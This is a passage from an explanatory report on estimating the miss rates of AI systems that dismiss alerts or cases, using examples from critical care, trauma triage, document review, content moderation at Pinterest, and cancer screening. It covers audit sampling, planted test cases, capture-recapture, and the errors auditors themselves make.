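Even there, software can get similar scores while silencing very different shares of real alarms. The 2015 winners scored 81.4 when their software had to decide at once and 85.0 when it could use another 30 seconds of data. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the software silenced 88% of the false alarms and 8% of the real ones when it decided at once, and 80% of the false alarms and 1% of the real ones with the extra data.

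A system that silences more genuine alarms can still score higher. In the worst of three runs on the 482 alarms, Syed and Yasaei's AI silenced three genuine alarms and 256 false ones. It scores 78.9% if its deferred alarms count as still sounding. An older neural network silenced about 11 genuine alarms and 295 false ones, and scored 80.1%. A hospital might reasonably prefer the lower-scoring AI, because it silenced about eight fewer genuine alarms, even though it left 39 more false ones sounding.

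The weight of five also applies to every rhythm, so silencing an alarm for a heart that has stopped is penalized no more than silencing one for a heart that is beating too slowly. Five is low by the standards of other fields. American radiologists' decisions on mammograms imply a ratio of 162 to one.

### Separate limits in trauma care

Trauma services usually set a separate limit for each kind of error. Under-triage means a severely injured patient doesn't get a trauma team or a trauma centre, so its rate is a false-negative rate. Over-triage means calling the team for someone who turns out not to need it. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* cites maximum under-triage rates of 5% from the American College of Surgeons and 10% from the Dutch Health Care Institute. According to the paper, the College may accept over-triage of up to 35%.

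Other papers quote different limits for over-triage. *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark* uses 25% to 50%, the range given in the American College of Surgeons' 2006 guidance, which the College had narrowed to 25% to 35% by 2014. The College's current standards, *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022, revised July 2025), require trauma centres to review their over-triage and under-triage rates, but the standard on those reviews sets no numerical limit. When someone asked whether older requirements, such as those on under-triage, still applied, the College replied that the 2022 edition should work on its own. The 5% limit for under-triage therefore now seems to be a common benchmark rather than a condition for accreditation.

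Services also rarely meet this benchmark. According to the Taipei study, no trauma system that covers all hospitals in its area meets the American or Dutch limit while keeping over-triage acceptable. Norway's 24% is nearly five times the American limit.

The advantage of separate limits over a single score is that a hospital can't make up for missed patients by calling fewer needless teams. But the limits depend on exact definitions. The Danish study defines over-triage as the share of team calls that were for patients without severe injuries. By that definition, the AI in the worked example has an over-triage rate of 84% (420 of 500). If over-triage meant the share of harmless cases that the AI flags, the rate would be 4.2% (420 of 9,900), well inside any of the limits.

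The measured rate of wrong dismissals also depends on the definition of a real case. *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway* found an under-triage rate of 15% with one standard score for severe injury and 18% with another. Of the under-triaged patients, 63% had met the national criteria for calling a trauma team. Better criteria would not have helped them, because the staff hadn't followed the existing ones.

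Limits can also vary with severity. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* describes an AI that advises people on how urgently they need care. Before analysing the results, the researchers set limits of 5% for under-triage of urgent cases, 15% for under-triage of other cases and 30% for over-triage. They based the 5% partly on the trauma benchmark, because there is no agreed standard for remote advice. Setting limits in advance stops researchers from choosing limits their AI already meets.

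### A minimum set of figures

An organisation that lets an AI dismiss cases could publish the following figures for each period. The right-hand column shows their values for the worked example.

| Figure | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Cases received | 10,000 |
| Base rate, with the definition of a real case | 1% (100 cases) |
| Dismissal rate | 95% (9,500 cases) |
| False-negative rate | 20% (20 of 100) |
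| False omission rate | 0.21% (20 of 9,500) |
| False alarms among flagged cases | 84% (420 of 500) |
| Incidents with no surviving alert | 20 of 100, as every case is separate |
| Misses by severity and subgroup | A count and a total for each |
| Real cases missed without the AI | 10 of 100, if one reviewer reads everything |

The last row makes the comparison fair, because the same false-negative rate can be worse than a fully staffed team's and better than an overloaded team's.

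The counts matter as much as the percentages, because they show when a rate depends on only a few cases, as with the four collapsed lungs. In practice, an organisation has to estimate its misses from an audit sample, so it should say how many dismissed cases people checked and give a margin of error. Treating related alerts as independent would make that margin too narrow. For example, the 5,037 alarms that Syed and Yasaei used came from 2,260 recordings, and alarms from the same recording share a patient and a monitor.

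## How to find wrongly dismissed cases

An organisation can get most of those figures from its own logs, but it has to search for wrongly dismissed cases. It can check a random sample of dismissed cases, have people read every case alongside the AI for a while, or plant cases that it knows are real. It can also trace known crimes and diseases back to earlier dismissals.

### Auditing a random sample

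The simplest method is to pick dismissed cases at random and have a person investigate each one as thoroughly as if the AI had flagged it. In the worked example, a 10% audit covers 950 of the 9,500 dismissed cases and costs $9,500 at $10 a review. On average, it finds two real cases. Each audited case represents ten dismissed ones, so finding two gives an estimate of 20 misses and a recall of 80%, which matches the true recall in the example.

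Luck has a large effect on any single audit, though. The table shows the likeliest results when the AI has really missed 20 cases.

| Real cases found | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12% | 0 | 100% | 68–100% |
| 1 | 27% | 10 | 89% | 59–99% |
| 2 | 29% | 20 | 80% | 53–97% |
| 3 | 19% | 30 | 73% | 48–93% |
| 4 | 9% | 40 | 67% | 44–88% |

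Even if an audit finds exactly two misses, the AI could be missing nearly half of the real cases or hardly any. A rise from one miss in last month's audit to three in this month's is therefore not enough to conclude that the AI has got worse. Auditing ten batches and pooling the results would turn up about 20 misses and narrow the interval to between 72% and 87%, as long as the AI and the mix of cases stayed the same.

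An audit also can't find a case that was never recorded, such as an alert that an exclusion blocked or a payment that a bank never monitored.

### Audits that find nothing

When an audit of *n* dismissed cases finds no misses, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the share of dismissed cases that are real is below about 3/*n*. If the share were exactly 3/*n*, the chance of drawing *n* harmless cases in a row would be about 5%. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of dismissed cases are real therefore requires auditing about 3,000 of them and finding no misses.

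The number of dismissed cases hardly affects how many need to be audited, unless the audit covers a large part of them. A rule such as "audit 10%" therefore gives a small organisation too few cases and a very large one far more than it needs.

A rate below 0.1% may also prove very little. At the supercomputing centre, only about 0.01% of alerts were connected to a successful attack, so an AI that dismissed every alert would still have a rate well below 0.1%. To show that an AI misses fewer than a tenth of those alerts, the team would have to show that the rate is below about 0.001%, which would take 300,000 audits without finding a wrongly dismissed alert. Nine people can't do that many, so a team with such rare cases needs other methods as well.

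Lawyers have long used this kind of audit. In a large lawsuit, software helps them choose which of perhaps millions of documents to read for relevance. They can then sample the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones they missed, which they call an elusion test. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, which is the same as the false omission rate.

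*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects to such phrases and to the term "statistically significant sample", and recommends simply stating the size of the random sample. The margin is a poor guide when real cases are rare. In the worked example, two per cent of the dismissed cases is 190, almost twice the number of real cases in the whole batch. A sample of 2,399 dismissed cases would still be more useful than the margin suggests, because it would contain about five misses and put recall between roughly 63% and 93%.

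Some legal teams use a stricter version called "accept on zero", in which they stop reading only if the sample contains no relevant documents. If it contains any, they use the sample to retrain the software, read more documents and test again. Lewis and colleagues point out that repeating the test until it passes makes the result too optimistic, because the review tends to stop when a sample misses the remaining relevant documents by chance.

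The same could happen to a team that adjusts its AI after each bad audit. In the worked example, a 10% audit has a 12% chance of finding nothing. If the adjustments made no difference, the team would have a better-than-even chance of a clean audit within six attempts. The team can avoid being misled by deciding in advance how many audits to run and reporting all of them.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

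Most of the cases checked in a random audit are almost certainly harmless. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes this inefficiency in fields such as fraud detection and rare diseases. It proposes making some cases more likely to be checked than others, adjusting the sampling as results come in, and correcting for the unequal sampling afterwards.

Suppose, as before, that 15 of the AI's 20 misses are among the 500 cases that scored just below its threshold, and the other five are among the remaining 9,000. An organisation could audit half of the borderline cases and about 8% of the rest. Each miss it found among the borderline cases would then count as two, and each miss it found among the rest as about 13.

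| Audit plan | Borderline cases audited | Other cases audited | Misses found on average | Typical error in the estimate of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 50 | 900 | 2 | 13 either way |
| Heavier near the threshold | 250 | 700 | 8 | 9 either way |
| Borderline cases only | 500 | 0 | 15 | Always 5 too low |

The heavier sampling takes as much review work as the plain audit, but the plain audit would need about 2,000 cases to be as precise. The heavier sampling also finds four times as many wrongly dismissed cases, and people can act on each one.

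The last plan finds the most misses for the least money, but it doesn't find the other five. Those may be the most worrying, because a new kind of attack that the AI doesn't recognise could get a very low score. Every dismissed case therefore needs some chance of being audited, however small, and the organisation has to record that chance when it draws the sample.

### Pinterest's weighted audit

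Pinterest uses this kind of correction in a working system. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for finding low-quality content. Simpler software handles the easy items first, and the model scores the rest. Items that score below a threshold pass automatically, and the others go to human reviewers. People also audit a sample of the passed items.

For each item the system stores the score, the decision and *q*, the chance that a person would check it. An item sent to reviewers has a *q* of about 1, and a passed item with a one-in-ten chance of an audit has a *q* of 0.1. Each low-quality item that people find then gets a weight of 1/*q*:

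**estimated false-negative rate = total weight of low-quality items found among passed items / total weight of all low-quality items found**

This is the Begg-Greenes correction for unchecked cases, except that every item can have its own chance of a check.

A rarely audited item can have a very large weight, so finding a single miss can change the estimate a lot. Gao and colleagues limit extreme weights to prevent this. The limit makes the estimate steadier but tends to make it too low, because the items with the largest weights are misses.

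The model raised the share of items passed automatically from 20.48% to 41.99%, with an estimated false-negative rate of 13.18%, slightly below the previous system's. Passing the same share at random would have missed about 42% of the low-quality items, so the model clearly does better than chance. Review productivity rose by about a quarter, and results arrived the same day instead of the next.

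In tests on stored data, the recipe that Pinterest chose for the model had passed even more items, 46.9%, and missed only 8.7% of the low-quality ones. The live traffic may have been different, but anyone who relied on the stored data would have expected fewer misses than the audits found. The 13.18% doesn't cover items that the simpler software passed earlier, and Gao and colleagues don't give the number of audited items or a margin of error. At Pinterest, a miss leaves some poor content up for longer, so a miss rate that is acceptable there might be far too high for a bank or a hospital.

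The audits also provide labels for retraining. Gao and colleagues tested retraining on six months of stored data, retraining the model each month on 50,000 items and testing it on the next month's items. The table shows what the average false-negative rate would have been if the lowest-scoring half of items had passed automatically.

| Retraining method | Low-quality items missed |
|---|---:|
| None | 21.69% |
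| Random selection of past items | 17.73% |
| Mixture of typical, borderline and recent items | 13.29% |

The software that chose the mixture had to keep the share of low-quality items and the spread of scores close to those in live traffic. This restriction seems to matter a great deal, because in a separate test on the final month, a model retrained mainly on its own past errors missed 71.92% of the low-quality items, while passing half of all items at random would have missed 50%. Finding misses is useful for retraining, but retraining the AI on them alone may make it much worse.

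### Reading everything alongside the AI

In shadow running, the AI gives verdicts on live cases, but people still handle every case as they did before. The team can then count the real cases the AI would have dismissed. Pinterest ran its model this way for three weeks before relying on it.

Shadow running costs much more than an audit because the organisation still pays for all the readings that the AI is supposed to save. In the worked example, reading the 9,500 dismissed cases costs $95,000. Reviewers who catch 90% of real cases would find 18 of the 20 misses, or about 13 if they and the AI tend to find the same cases hard. They should not see the AI's verdicts, which could make them less careful. A three-week run may not include a rare kind of case, and it can't detect a decline in the AI's accuracy that begins after the run ends.

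Neither method of reading reveals the cases that both the people and the AI miss, but the overlap between the cases each finds can be used to estimate how many there are. Ecologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, then later check what share of a second catch is marked.

AITIC, a Spanish trial, applied two screening strategies to the same women. According to OncoDaily, standard reading found 198 cancers and the AI strategy found 228, including 174 that both found. The AI strategy found 88% of the cancers that standard reading found (174/198). If it also found 88% of all the cancers present, the total would be about 259 (228/0.88). The two strategies together found 252, which would leave about seven that neither found.

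The Swedish MASAI trial suggests a much higher number. Its two groups had interval cancer rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women (Gommers et al.). At those rates, the 31,301 women in AITIC would have about 49 to 55 cancers diagnosed between screenings, and both strategies would have missed all of them.

| Cancers that both strategies missed | Total cancers | Found by standard reading | Found by the AI strategy |
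|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7, from the overlap | 259 | 76% | 88% |
| 50, from MASAI's rates | 302 | 66% | 75% |

The AI strategy does better on either assumption, but the share of cancers that it finds is quite different.

One reason for the gap is that capture-recapture assumes the two methods make their mistakes independently, but a faint tumour is hard for a radiologist to see with or without AI. In the worked example, if the reviewers' mistakes were independent of the AI's, both would find 72 of the same cases, and the formula would give the correct total (90 × 80/72 = 100). With the moderate correlation used earlier, a phi of 0.4, both would find about 77 of the same cases. The formula would then give a total of about 94, which implies that both missed hardly any cases, when they had actually missed about seven.

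The estimated total can also be too high. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* found that an AI was especially good at detecting a slow-growing type of breast cancer, while two human readers caught four aggressive "triple-negative" tumours that the AI missed. When two methods specialise in different cases like this, they have fewer finds in common, which raises the estimate.

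Some interval cancers also could not have been found on the original scan. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) explains that interval cancers include tumours that went unnoticed at screening and tumours that developed afterwards. The women in AITIC also had the benefit of both strategies, so they should have fewer interval cancers than either group in MASAI. The number of visible cancers that both strategies missed is therefore probably more than seven and fewer than 50.

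The overlap also can't show how many of these cancers were in scans that the AI dismissed. The AI strategy left those scans unread, so it found no cancers in them, and there is no overlap among them to base an estimate on.

### Planting known cases

An organisation can also plant test cases that should not be dismissed and check whether the AI dismisses them. A security team might stage a harmless copy of an attack on its own network, and a bank might create an account that behaves like a money launderer's. This is efficient because every planted case tests the AI for wrongful dismissal, whereas reviewers in an ordinary audit have to go through hundreds of harmless cases to find one wrongly dismissed case.

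Airports test their human screeners with software that inserts stored pictures of guns, bombs and knives into X-ray images of passengers' bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). This gives screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide, and makes threats seem less rare. Under European rules, many airports retrain screeners who miss too many of these pictures, and those screeners must pass a test before resuming work.

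At the airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the inserted threats. But 51 screeners who rated 600 of the images judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener can catch such a threat by noticing that the image looks wrong. If screeners caught the threats in all of the unrealistic images, they caught only about 82% of the others. The problem was mostly confined to images of loose items in trays, 65% of which looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

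An organisation needs only a small number of planted cases. The table uses figures that Lewis and colleagues calculated for document review. It shows how many planted cases an AI can miss while the organisation remains 95% confident that its recall is at least 80%, and the chance that a good AI would pass.

| Known real cases tested | Misses allowed | Chance that an AI with 90% recall passes |
|---:|---:|---:|
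| 14 | 0 | 23% |
| 22 | 1 | 34% |
| 30 | 2 | 41% |
| 50 | 5 | 62% |
| 158 | 23 | 97% |

Fourteen cases are enough if the AI catches them all. But most AIs with 90% recall would miss at least one and fail, and a perfect AI would fail if someone had mislabelled a single case, so a larger test is fairer.

These figures assume that the known cases are a random sample of real ones, but planted cases never are. People can plant only the kinds of attack or crime they have thought of, often the kinds they designed the system to catch. In Canale's initial simulations, far fewer attacks reached analysts for attack types he had written after adjusting his rules. The person who tunes the AI should therefore not plant the cases.

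The organisation also has to stop anyone from responding to a planted attack as though it were real, and then remove the planted attacks from its records. If they stay in, they will inflate the base rate, and the next version of the AI may learn to recognise planted attacks instead of real ones.

### Following up what happened later

Some missed cases are discovered without any test. Cardholders dispute fraudulent payments, investigators trace a break-in back to its first steps, and doctors diagnose cancer in people whose earlier screening was clear. The organisation can then look up whether the AI dismissed an alert, a person closed one, or the software never raised one. Each problem needs a different fix.

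In *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023) matched about three million Polish cervical smear tests from 2010 to 2013 with the national cancer registry. People rather than an AI had read the slides. Within 42 months, 613 normal results and 1,306 abnormal ones were followed by a cancer diagnosis. That is only about two in every 10,000 normal results, so a random audit of them would have needed thousands of slides to find one that preceded a cancer diagnosis.

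Three experienced pathologists then re-examined the slides. At least two of them judged 204 of the 374 slides in the final analysis (55%) to be abnormal, so the original reader had probably missed something. They agreed that 91 (24%) were normal. Better reading would not have helped with those, because the sample had missed the abnormal cells or the cancer had developed later. Another 47 slides were too poor to judge. For the remaining 32, no two pathologists agreed.

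Matching records takes little work once the databases exist, but it can take years. The pathologists did most of their work between 2019 and 2021, up to 11 years after the tests, and by then some laboratories had destroyed their normal slides, as the law allowed. Security teams have the same problem if they delete old logs. An organisation that plans to follow up its dismissals has to keep the evidence for at least as long as a miss usually takes to surface.

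Follow-up also finds only the misses that cause visible harm. An unnoticed intrusion doesn't prompt an investigation, and a money launderer whose alert was dismissed won't report the bank's mistake. The number of known misses is therefore a lower bound on the total.

### When the auditors are wrong

Re-examining cases finds wrong dismissals only if the reviewers get the answer right, and in cervical screening they often don't. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that most American laboratories calculated their sensitivity by re-examining slides they had called normal, and usually got a figure well above 95%. Large blinded studies found a sensitivity of around 80%. The laboratories' figures were too high because the second look also missed abnormal slides. In one trial, it caught only 30% of the abnormal slides that the first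 had missed, and none of those with more serious abnormalities.

Auditors that poor would make the AI in the worked example look much better than it is. A 10% audit would contain an average of two real cases, and the auditors would recognise an average of 0.6 cases. The organisation would therefore estimate six misses instead of 20, and a recall of 93% instead of 80%.

Renshaw and colleagues correct for this by putting the quick look first. At their laboratory in Montreal, a technologist spent 45 to 90 seconds on each slide before a colleague examined it fully without knowing the result. The laboratory then calculated what share of the abnormal slides found by the colleague had also been caught by the quick look. If that share were half, the laboratory would assume that the quick look had also caught only half of the colleague's misses, and would double the number of misses found. Over 51,792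 smears, the corrected sensitivity was 85% in one period and 88% in the next. Even these figures may be too high, because a slide that one person missed is probably harder than average for the other.

Auditors can also see problems that aren't there. Macios and colleagues mixed the suspect slides with randomly chosen ones so that the pathologists wouldn't know which were which. Of 830 random slides that the original readers had called normal, the pathologists judged 198 (24%) to be abnormal. Cancer was so rare that few of those women can have had it, although some may have had early changes. The 55% for the suspect slides therefore probably overstates how many the original readers could reasonably have caught.

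When real cases are rare, a much smaller error rate than that would ruin an audit. If auditors wrongly called just 1% of harmless cases real, a 10% audit in the worked example would produce nine or ten false finds alongside the two genuine ones. The organisation would then estimate about 115 misses and a recall of 41%. Someone else should therefore check every apparent miss, preferably with better evidence such as a biopsy or a conversation with the customer. This takes little work because an audit finds so few.

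Mixing cases the AI flagged into the audit makes it harder for auditors to assume that it dismissed every case they see. Adding cases already known to be real also makes it possible to measure how many of them the auditors catch. At least two Welsh laboratories added known positive slides for this purpose, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh cervical screening programme.

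### Using the methods together

Wales also chose to re-examine every normal slide for about 60 seconds rather than fully re-read 10% of them, after research suggested that the two methods prevented equal numbers of misses. In the worked example, a quick look at all 9,500 dismissed cases, at one minute each, takes as long as a careful audit of 950 at ten minutes each. If the quick look caught only 30% of the misses, it would find six real cases, while the audit would find two. But the audit gives a better estimate of how many misses remain, so the choice depends on whether the organisation mainly wants to find cases or measure the AI.

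The US federal rules in eCFR's *Analytic Systems* combine several methods for checking cervical smears. A laboratory must re-examine at least 10% of the smears that its staff call normal before it reports those results. The sample must be random and include patients with a higher than average risk. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a serious precancerous change, the laboratory must also review all of her normal results from the previous five years that it still has. An organisation that lets an AI dismiss cases could adopt a similar rule.

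A search for wrongly dismissed cases could begin with a shadow run, followed by random audits with extra checks near the threshold, and planted cases for dangers too rare to turn up in an audit. Every confirmed miss could go into a permanent test set for later versions of the AI. The people who run these checks shouldn't depend on the managers who benefit from a short queue. U.S. Bank, for example, stopped its below-threshold tests when the results became inconvenient.

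One method can also reveal another's failures. Suppose an audit of 10% of the payments that the AI dismissed finds no fraud, but customers later report 40 frauds among those dismissed payments. If the sample was random and the auditors could recognise these frauds, the chance of finding none was about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰). More likely, the auditors can't identify this kind of fraud or the sample wasn't random, and a larger audit of the same sort would solve neither problem.
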